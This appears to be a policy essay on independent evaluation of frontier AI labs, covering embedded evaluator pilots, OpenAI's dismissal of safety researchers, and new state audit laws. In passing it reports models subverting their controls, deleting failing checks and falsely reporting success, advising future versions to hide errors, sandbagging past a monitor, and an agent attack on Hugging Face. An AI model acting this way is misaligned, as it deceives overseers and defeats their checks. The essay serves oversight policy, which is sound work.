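A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* criticized OpenAI for demanding very restrictive conditions and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral body to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates an air crash in the United States. The criticism of the terms is good, but the board's powers come from law, whereas METR had only OpenAI's invitation.

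### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside investigators need a lab's staff to explain the data and point out what is missing. Wijk and colleagues spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed their main technical contact, Tomek Korbak, and two other researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

OpenAI first said that an investigation had confirmed that all three mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", as quoted in AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Its research leaders gave a longer account on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the policies were clear and the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described in public. They denied that the dismissals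 had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI had never fired anyone for that. They also said that the company is very forgiving of good-faith mistakes, and that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. OpenAI gave few details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it had dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the underlying reason was that he had repeatedly warned that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation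 of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three researchers wrote in an open letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

The two accounts may differ less on the facts than on the motive. Balesni could have removed everything he thought sensitive and still have shared something that OpenAI's rules protected. The public can't check this, because neither the information nor the group that received it has been identified, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's first report. The connection between the dismissals and the Hugging Face investigation comes from Korbak, not the Wall Street Journal.

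Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious. A researcher who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and may avoid them all. OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing the three cases by publishing rules on what staff may tell an evaluator and who can approve further disclosures.

Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, so it did not pull back in the way he feared.

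### When secrecy is justified

Withholding is easiest to justify when details are dangerous, as with the unrepaired software flaws that Irregular found while testing Astra. Wijk and colleagues themselves left out some search terms because the terms included the names of outside services that nobody had yet publicly linked to the incident. Such reasons often stop applying with time, so delaying publication of the details works better than removing them permanently.

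Trade secrets are more difficult. A lab may spend heavily on a training method, and it will not show the method to outsiders if a rival could read about it a month later. Confidentiality therefore gets testers access they would not otherwise have. But the same facts may be needed to judge the risk, as a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters. For example, details of how OpenAI trained the model behind the Hugging Face attack are valuable to competitors, but they are also part of the explanation for the attack.

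A lab also has a reason to define "trade secret" too broadly. Anthropic and OpenAI may soon go public at very high valuations, and an embarrassing finding could cost them more than a leaked method. If the lab alone decides what is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting an invention or its share price.

The labs' concern about staff moving to rivals is also reasonable, since the same small group of specialists tests several labs' models. But the remedies Reuters describes have drawbacks. Employees may be less frank with an evaluator while a colleague listens. A ban on working at two labs at once would be hard to manage with so few qualified evaluators, because a person tied to OpenAI for several months could not help Anthropic during that time. A ban on passing information between projects, with penalties for breaking it, would address the same danger and still let evaluators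 work for more than one lab.

Testers also have secrets, such as test questions that must stay out of a model's training data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' privacy especially badly. It explores using cryptography and special hardware to protect both sides. In principle, such a system could run a secret test on a secret model and release only the score. That would help with a standard set of questions, but a report like METR's depends on people reading the evidence and quoting from it.

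One reason to publish test results is to let outsiders check the tester's work. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on the website of Canada's industry department, recommends that evaluators maximise transparency by default. Readers should be able to judge an evaluation's quality and limits, and other evaluators should be able to repeat it where feasible. If a tester publishes only its conclusions, readers have to take them on trust, as they would if the lab had tested itself. Publication also lets other labs look for the same fault, as Anthropic did after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

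The simplest remedy is for testers to mark every redaction and state whether it affects the conclusions, as METR did. OpenAI's answer to Reuters suggests that the company accepts a weaker version, in which evaluators may say whether OpenAI made major redactions. The tester, rather than the lab, needs to decide what counts as major. Even then, readers would know that evidence is missing but still couldn't see it.

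A tester can often supply part of the missing information. In the invented sentence about the monitor, "fewer than a quarter" would keep the exact figures secret and still show that the monitor performed badly. Wijk and colleagues similarly paraphrased the agents' reasoning. The lab and tester could also agree on a short list of protected subjects before the work begins, so that the lab cannot claim a new trade secret after reading a draft it dislikes.

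For disputes that remain, a third party trusted by both sides, such as a government institute, could read the full report and state publicly whether the redacted version represents it fairly. This would give one more organisation access to the lab's secrets, which some labs would resist. It also would not help when the lab never shows the tester the information. According to Mother Jones, the agreement OpenAI made with Apollo in November allows OpenAI to withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons. In that case the tester can only report what it asked for and did not get, if its contract allows.

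## What do evaluators gain by working inside the lab?

Embedded evaluators can get access to training records, unreleased models and the people who build them, which other outside testers rarely have. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders the kind of access an employee has. The terms OpenAI's evaluators accepted in November give them less than that, but much more than the three days Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra.

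### The September pledges

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that each leading AI company commit to "giving ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic was the first to commit to this, without waiting for its rivals.

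Dario Amodei's reason for having evaluators work inside Anthropic was that, although its safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator inside the company could compare the reports with what its staff actually do.

The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman called "independent evaluators with employee-like access" a great idea and added, "we will do the same", according to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*. He did not repeat the word "ongoing", but readers could fairly assume he included it in his commitment.

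"Employee-like" access is a vague standard, because employees don't see everything. METR suggested a more exact one in October. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying that evaluators of unreleased models would ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that "an employee studying similar questions would typically have". A lab could meet this standard without showing evaluators its payroll or product plans.

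Amodei compares embedded evaluators to a regulator's supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But those supervisors answer to a public authority with legal powers over the bank, while an embedded evaluator has only a contract with the lab.

Other companies have been less specific. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but named no policy. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Neither response shows that xAI or Google DeepMind has let evaluators in, and Meta's position is unclear.

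### Faculty at Anthropic

On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty would lead the first embedded team. Faculty's staff will red-team models, assess their alignment and test safeguards. Anthropic says embedded evaluators will have access "comparable to an employee's", which will let them watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees.

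That closely matches Amodei's pledge. However, Anthropic said it was still working out many of the details, and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The announcement doesn't establish whether Faculty can choose its own questions, interview anyone it likes or publish a finding that Anthropic disputes.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, but says the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. Urgency is a serious argument for paying directly, because Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a badly behaved swarm of AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and a common fund would need contributors, rules and someone to choose the evaluators.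 Until such a fund exists, Anthropic will be paying the firm that checks its work.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money will build capacity for independent evaluation, while Accenture describes it more broadly as investment in AI safety. The figure therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much Faculty will earn from Anthropic.

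Anthropic is also discussing embedded work with METR and other organisations, which would use their own funding. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic plans to try different funding arrangements with different evaluators, which could allow a comparison of evaluators it pays with those it doesn't.

By the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers had signed a public letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies. Accenture may already fall short of this standard, because it works with Anthropic to get businesses to use the lab's tools. Anthropic says Accenture's experience with business customers is an advantage because it shows how people use AI in practice. That experience should help Faculty test safeguards for ordinary business use, but it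 is less obviously useful for finding out whether a model has learned to deceive its developers.

Anthropic's partnership with Accenture is not exclusive. In September, the lab said it would announce more evaluators "in the coming weeks", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Transluce, METR and Goodfire on 16 November. In a passage quoted by ITPro, OpenAI says evaluators will get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. These include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

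Apollo will send six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for "subversion", in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions, for example by weakening the controls on itself or later models.

Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to get a high score. The two organisations intend to do a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), Transluce also plans to study how OpenAI uses the test results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

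METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. The agreement limits the first phase to that run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. METR also expects to test how well OpenAI's monitoring catches misbehaving models.

Goodfire's researchers will study what happens inside models during training to help OpenAI find and fix faults.

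The table combines published terms with METR's general policies on payment and conflicts. "Not established" means the public evidence does not settle the point.

| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Not established | Not established |
| Scope | Four claims about subversion | OpenAI's late-stage alignment tests | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Monitoring and debugging training runs |
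| Systems seen | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring systems | A few models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests and records | Checkpoints, training and test records, monitoring records | Model internals during training |
| Contact with employees | Staff authorised by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names | Pre-approved researchers, according to Mother Jones | Not established | Works with OpenAI's researchers; limits not established |
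| Payment | Not established | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | None, under METR's general policy | Not established |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
| Attestation (OpenAI's formal confirmation of what employees said) | Required unless Apollo can establish the point independently | Not mentioned in its announcement | Not established | Not established |
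| Conflict disclosure | Not established for this pilot | Report will use the AEF-1 standard | General policy of disclosing conflicts it cannot remove | Not established |
| Cooling-off period before joining the lab | Not established | Not mentioned in its announcement | Not established | Not established |

### What the evaluators can now check

Apollo will assess four claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence. Mowshowitz reproduces OpenAI's list.

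The first claim is that training did not give the model an incentive for subversion. Suppose a coding model can't fix a program, so it deletes the check that the program keeps failing and reports success. If the automatic marker gives it full marks, reinforcement learning will make the model more likely to do this again. Someone testing the finished model might discover that it hides errors, but an evaluator with the training records could also see that the marker had rewarded it for doing so. OpenAI could then correct the marker as well as the model's behaviour.

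Something similar may have happened already. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising future versions of itself to hide errors and misaligned behaviour from users. A test of the released model might not reveal when the model began doing this or what encouraged it.

Evaluators can also use training data to check whether a good test result is misleading. If a lab has trained a model on examples of accepting shutdown, the model's success in a shutdown test may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, has argued that evaluators need deep access to check this, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

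The second claim is that strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion. Apollo already does this kind of testing from outside, so working inside would mainly give it more time, more computing power and access to more versions of the model. It could also use records of real work inside OpenAI to build more realistic scenarios, which a model might be less likely to recognise as tests.

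The third claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Even a perfect test of a model's present behaviour can't settle this, because the claim is about past events and the evidence is in OpenAI's own logs. Apollo will see behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged, but it will also need to look for incidents they missed. Its access covers only agreed models and periods, so even a thorough search that found nothing would not rule out subversion by other models or in other periods.

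The fourth claim is that people could detect the reasoning behind subversion. There is already reason to doubt this, because a monitor missed most of the mistakes Astra made on purpose in OpenAI's test. Apollo could study the reasoning and the monitors together and find out whether a better monitor would have caught more of them.

METR's and Transluce's assignments also depend on internal records. METR can compare checkpoints from the same training run to see when a bad behaviour appeared. Transluce can read the alignment tests and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a system is safe enough. Reading them could expose gaps like the one in OpenAI's planted-target test, which missed a failure that the UK institute found in Astra.

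A large training run can produce more records than people can read, so the evaluators will probably need AI to search them. The Hugging Face investigators found errors in this kind of analysis, so even with access to more evidence, evaluators can't do a thorough assessment unless they have enough time and staff to check the AI's output.

### How the access compares with the pledge

Transluce says in its announcement that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilots let evaluators examine more than the finished model, as Amodei proposed, but the two with published lengths are temporary, and OpenAI sets the limits of each assessment in advance. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilots do not fulfil Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI's announcement linked the work to the White House accord, which calls for independent assessment,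 but did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

The limits on contact with employees are among the clearest departures from the pledge. OpenAI selects the people Apollo may interview. If an employee not on the list contacts Apollo, it must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee who wanted to report a problem without alerting management would therefore have reason to keep quiet.

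Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed really able to talk to employees. She argues that interviews help evaluators find what they have missed.

After the dismissals at OpenAI in October, one advantage of an approved list is that staff on it know they can speak to Apollo. OpenAI could keep this advantage and remove much of the drawback by letting any employee contact an evaluator in confidence about a safety problem.

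Von Arx also objects that none of the evaluators can use OpenAI's internal Slack. Engineers often discuss faults in chat before anyone writes a formal report, and an evaluator who reads only official documents may never learn what to ask for. OpenAI has good reason not to share every conversation, since many will be about personal matters or unrelated products, but it could give evaluators access to just the channels where staff discuss training and safety.

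Critics also consider the evaluators' assignments too narrow. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted to work out the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents, which could require following a problem across training runs. Under the agreement, METR can explore freely within the largest run but needs OpenAI's consent to go beyond it.

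Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, wrote that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors had employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak is not neutral, because he is in dispute with OpenAI over his dismissal, but the published terms support his point about access.

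Mother Jones criticises OpenAI for setting different terms for each evaluator and for having the final say over much of what they investigate. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Some variation in terms is reasonable because the assignments differ. Goodfire needs more access to study a model's internals than Transluce needs to review a written test. But the different assignments don't explain why one evaluator should have fewer rights to interview staff than another.

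OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive models and tools.

The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with pilots, and OpenAI may learn from them how to open more of its systems safely. But missing standards don't excuse Altman's wording, because he could have promised a limited trial from the start.

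The evaluators have not overstated their access. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights, and it considers it essential that OpenAI agreed to let it describe the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce will also explain how any refusals of access affected its conclusions. These disclosures can't replace the missing evidence, but they make it harder for OpenAI to present a narrow assessment as a general finding of safety.

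### Whether OpenAI can hide bad findings

Under Apollo's published terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect those conclusions.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable.

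These rules limit the reasons OpenAI can give for keeping information secret, but embarrassing evidence will often be confidential too. For example, if Apollo discovers that a reward encouraged a model to hide its mistakes, OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the details of that reward as a trade secret.

The attestation rule could keep even more from the public. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. For example, if an engineer said that a team had switched off a monitor for a weekend, Apollo would need either logs showing this or OpenAI's confirmation before it could report it.

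This rule has a sensible basis, because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. But some important facts, such as pressure on a safety team to approve a model quickly, leave little written evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't publish the information.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, apart from redactions, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This removes much of the public benefit of working inside the lab, because one of those models drove most of the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce finds a similar danger in the unreleased model it examines, it can tell OpenAI but not the public.

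Transluce will also send its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce disputes access or redactions, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. This gives people outside the company's management a chance to act on findings that OpenAI keeps from the public. However, the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment, so its review is a weaker check than review by a regulator or an independent body.

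### Which engagements are independent assessments

Evaluators described as "embedded" can have very different relationships with the lab. The most useful distinctions are who chooses the questions, who pays and who the findings are for.

METR takes no fee for evaluations and will decide what to look for within the selected run, so its alignment assessment has the strongest claim to independence on those two points. But OpenAI controls the run and METR's access, and METR can't follow evidence beyond them without permission.

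Transluce is also unpaid and controls the text of its report, but the report has a narrower subject, which is whether OpenAI's alignment tests work. Checking this is still valuable because OpenAI relies on those tests when it decides what to release. A favourable report would give readers a reason to trust the tests Transluce reviewed, but it would not show that OpenAI's models are safe.

Apollo and OpenAI have agreed on four claims for Apollo to assess. Apollo will reach its own conclusions and publish them in two reports, the first on the incentives in training and the second on evaluations, internal use and whether people could detect subversion. This is closer to an audit than to consulting, because Apollo will tell the public whether the evidence supports particular claims. Apollo generally charges clients, but it is not clear whether OpenAI is paying for this pilot, which readers need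 to know to judge its independence.

Goodfire's assignment is the closest to contract work, as Mowshowitz also concludes, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The work may make the models safer, perhaps more than a critical report would. But helping a lab fix its models is a different job from telling outsiders whether the lab has succeeded. If Goodfire later assessed models it had helped improve, it would partly be judging its own work.

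Faculty is harder to classify because its tasks include checks that could support a public audit, but Anthropic pays it and, when the partnership began, had not settled how Faculty would report. Its work will be a paid independent assessment if it can publish critical findings and describe any access it was refused, but closer to internal consulting if Anthropic must approve its conclusions.

### The price of working closely

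Working inside a lab gives evaluators more evidence, but it also brings them closer to the people they are judging. Over several months, they may make friends there, start to see problems as the lab's staff do, or hope for a job. They also depend on the lab for computers, workspace and explanations of unfamiliar data. The Hugging Face investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, yet they acknowledged that concern for relations with labs had influenced their report.

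This influence could affect the questions an evaluator asks more than the answers. An evaluator who relies on a helpful engineer may not think to check whether the engineer's own system is at fault. Neither a ban on payment nor a rule against suppressing bad findings would prevent this.

A cooling-off period before evaluators can join the lab could give them less reason to impress a possible employer. Rotating evaluators regularly could weaken their personal ties to lab staff, though each new evaluator would need time to learn the lab's systems. Evaluators could also ask colleagues outside the lab to challenge their conclusions, but confidentiality rules may limit what those colleagues can see.

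There is no good evidence yet on how large this effect is in AI. For claims about training or internal use, the evidence gained by working inside the lab probably outweighs it, because a more distant evaluator may be unable to check those claims at all. The case for working inside is weaker when testing a public product's safeguards, which outsiders can attack without relying on the lab's staff or working in its offices.

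## Which rules would make testers more independent?

Testers would be most independent if someone other than the lab chose and paid them, and if they had a legal right to see what they need. None of the main laws and agreements on outside AI testing does all of this yet. The new American laws mainly limit how a lab can pay its auditor and what other ties the two can have, but they let the lab choose the auditor.

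Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). California's governor signed two related laws on 9 September 2026, but neither requires a lab to hire an auditor. SB 813 lets the state designate qualified assessors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets rules for their conduct.

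Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to use outside evaluators. The one-page White House accord of 29 September encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC.

| Rule | Who it covers | When it applies | What independence requires | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Yearly audits from 1 January 2028 | No financial interest between lab and auditor; pay cannot depend on the result | State attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
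| California SB 813 | Auditors that want to become IVOs | State must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 | No operational or management dependence on the lab; pay cannot depend on the result | Government Operations Agency, which can end a designation |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law | 1 January 2029 | No relationship likely to impair objectivity; no auditing of one's own work | The same agency, which can strike auditors off and refer them to the attorney general |
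| EU code of practice | Companies that sign its safety chapter | New models since August 2025 | Qualified evaluators from outside the company | European Commission's AI Office |
| White House accord | Companies that signed it | Since 29 September 2026 | Not defined | Nobody |

The American laws mostly cover audits of a company's procedures, not tests of its models. An Illinois auditor checks whether a lab has published a safety framework, followed it and reported what the law requires. If the framework promises outside hacking tests, the auditor can check whether the lab ran them. But a lab that promises little can pass easily, and the auditor does not have to test a model. AB 1405 covers audits of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. Irregular's hacking tests and Apollo's deception tests would probably fall outside both laws.

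The EU code requires companies to have outsiders test their models, with two exceptions. A company can skip the outside test if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a comparable model that has already been through the code's process. It can also skip the test if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception could matter a great deal for risks that only one or two organisations can test.

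### Who pays

Illinois and California both let a lab pay its own assessor, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. OpenAI and Apollo say they already follow this rule, but an assessor could still favor a lab in the hope of getting another contract.

Illinois also forbids a lab to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The definitions in a late version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, do not cover the term "financial interest". Shares would clearly count, but it is less clear whether a sales partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic would.

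California's rule is broader. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must turn down an audit if any "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count. Accenture's sales partnership might well count if Faculty carried out an audit covered by the law.

AB 1405 also bars auditors from judging systems they helped to design, build or run. A firm that trained a lab's model to resist attacks could not then audit that protection. This would address one conflict of interest for vendors that sell both tests and fixes.

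An earlier version of AB 1405 banned auditors from taking a job with a lab for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job while they are taking part in the audit, so they could start negotiating with the lab as soon as the audit ends. Someone who moves from a lab to an auditor must wait 12 months before auditing work for which they had significant responsibility at the lab.

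### Who chooses the tester

All of these rules leave the choice of tester to the lab. In Illinois, the lab hires its auditor each year, and the audit provisions don't stop it from replacing a critical auditor with a friendlier one the following year. The new firm would have to meet the legal requirements, but the lab would not have to explain the change.

Licensing would limit which testers a lab could use but still let the lab choose among them. In June 2025, the nonprofit Fathom proposed that governments license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to check whether AI companies meet set safety criteria. CNBC describes the proposed system as a marketplace, which suggests that companies would pick their own IVO from those with a license. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, includes IVOs as a key provision. Fathom helped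 draft the bill, and OpenAI has told one of the bill's sponsors that it supports the IVO provision.

In a public letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman compares the letter's proposed embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at American nuclear power stations. But those inspectors work for a public regulator, and the power station doesn't select them. Evaluators under the letter's model would still need an invitation from the lab.

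### Who guarantees access

Illinois gives auditors the clearest legal right to information. A lab must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including complete versions of documents it has published with redactions. The lab can require auditors to read the material on its premises and can restrict what they copy or write down. These precautions are sensible for model weights, but if the lab applied them to everything, auditors could find it hard to document a serious finding.

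The law doesn't specify whether "materials" include the model itself, and the lab and its auditor may disagree about what is reasonably necessary. If the lab withholds something the auditor considers necessary, the auditor can report the gap or refuse to certify the results, but the attorney general would have to sue the lab to enforce the right. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company the audit rule covers. For a much larger lab, the embarrassment would probably matter more than the fine.

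Neither of California's two laws gives assessors a right to enter a lab, but AB 1405 requires auditors to describe any important gaps in the evidence or access they had. This gives them a legal reason to resist a client who wants those gaps left out.

Standard levels of assurance could stop labs from negotiating access down case by case. Miles Brundage, who founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing, led the paper that proposed four such levels. A law could state which level a lab needs, and an auditor without enough access for that level would have to give a lower one. But current practice has reached only the lowest level, so nobody can yet perform the audits that a law requiring a high level would call for.

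### Who protects publication

An Illinois lab must publish its auditor's report and a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving the report, so it can't withhold a bad report as it could under an ordinary contract. The lab can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

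But the lab makes those redactions itself, and the state receives the same redacted copy as the public. DLA Piper notes that no Illinois body has an explicit right to the full report, so officials would have trouble checking a lab's claim that something is a trade secret.

The legislature could fix this fairly easily by giving the attorney general the full report. The late version of the bill already exempts unredacted audit reports from public records requests, so officials could read them without having to release them.

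California requires less public disclosure. Under AB 1405, an auditor must give its report to the company it audited, but neither has to publish it. SB 813 requires IVOs to report every year to the state and the legislature on their methods and on funding changes that could affect their independence. These reports will help people judge the IVOs, but they don't have to include what the IVOs found at any lab.

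The Forum's letter goes further and asks that evaluators control their own findings. But a lab that rejects these terms can look for a tester that will accept worse ones, so the letter will have the most effect if the best-known testers all refuse to work without the terms it sets out.

### Who checks competence

Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and experience working with specialists in frontier safety. The lab judges whether an auditor meets these requirements when it hires one, and the attorney general could challenge a poor choice later.

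SB 813 gives a public agency the job of vetting testers. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must submit their qualifications and proposed methods. The agency must then consider whether they have enough technical staff, manage their conflicts of interest and can reach conclusions free from the lab's control. Its procedures for suspending an IVO must consider false statements, poor records and "lapses in cybersecurity". The last of these could cover a failure like Irregular's open test networks.

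A place on the AB 1405 register proves much less. Auditors must describe their services and standards to the state, and the law requires them to assign people with the necessary skills. But the agency does not examine auditors before they register, and it must state that registration is not an endorsement. Licensed accountants can meet many of the law's requirements by following their own professional rules, and California's accountancy board would investigate complaints about them. Those rules are much more mature than any in AI testing, but an accountant who follows them could still know little about how a model deceives its developers.

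An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have created a stronger standard-setter than the final law does. According to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a new state commission would have written both minimum and advanced standards for audits. The final law instead requires an existing agency to consider standards that others have written and to consult working groups.

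### How a pooled fund would run

A pooled fund that hired the testers would address both who pays them and who chooses them. Koivula and Tlaie set out the main parts of such a scheme in 2025 but left many details open, so the deadlines and procedures below are illustrations.

The money would come from a levy, which Koivula and Tlaie suggest setting at 0.05% of what each company invests in developing general-purpose AI. A company investing $100 billion a year would pay $50 million, and three companies investing $180 billion a year between them would give the fund $90 million. The levy would have to cover spending on rented computing, or a lab that owns few data centres would pay very little.

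Contributions to the proposed fund are voluntary, so a lab unhappy with its results could stop paying. A law could make contributions compulsory. Illinois plans to charge large developers part of the cost of administering its frontier AI law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and a testing levy could work similarly.

The fund would keep a list of approved testers for each risk, chosen for their track record and security. Suppose a lab tells the fund that a new model will need a hacking test in two months. Four testers qualify, but one also sells the lab a security product. The fund excludes that one and picks one of the other three at random. Random assignment was one of the changes that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful. After a few years, the fund would move the tester to another lab, much as companies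 listed in Britain have to change their auditors.

Some risks would have only one qualified tester, so a draw would be pointless. The fund could still set that tester's fee and terms, so the lab would have less influence than it has now.

Funding doesn't guarantee the tester access to the lab, so each contributing lab could sign a contract to admit whoever the fund assigns. The contract would set a minimum period of access and list the model versions and records the lab will provide. Only a law could force a lab to let the tester in, but if a lab refused, the fund could publish the refusal and still pay the tester for the weeks it had set aside, so that the tester would lose no income by annoying the lab.

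The tester would send its draft to the lab and the fund at the same time. The lab might have ten working days to point out errors and request redactions, but only on subjects agreed beforehand. The fund would pay for competent work regardless of the findings. It could also have a second team repeat a sample of the tests, because a tester paid by the fund can still be careless.

If the lab and tester disagreed about access or a redaction, a panel with no members from either side would decide within a few days. The panel could order the tester to remove a dangerous detail but not to change a conclusion, and the lab could publish a reply. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected way for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. Under a voluntary scheme, the heaviest penalty might be expulsion, which might not deter a lab that wants to avoid scrutiny.

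The fund could also have conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, provide the initial money and that an independent nonprofit run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. If the fund's managers feared losing contributions, they might approve testers the labs liked. If the managers came from the same small circle as today's evaluators and donors, Bak-Coleman's complaint about shared connections would apply to the fund too.

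Government money would remove the dependence on contributors but make testing depend more on politics. Hurel and colleagues report that in 2025 the US government refocused CAISI on national security, including weaknesses in other countries' AI systems and foreign influence through them. Public funding doesn't guarantee access either, as the UK institute found with Claude Mythos 5.1.

### Objections and replies

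Too few people may be able to do these audits. Latham & Watkins, which advises companies on complying with the Illinois law, expects the law's requirements to considerably reduce the number of available auditors in the short term. Ordinary auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or not be independent enough.

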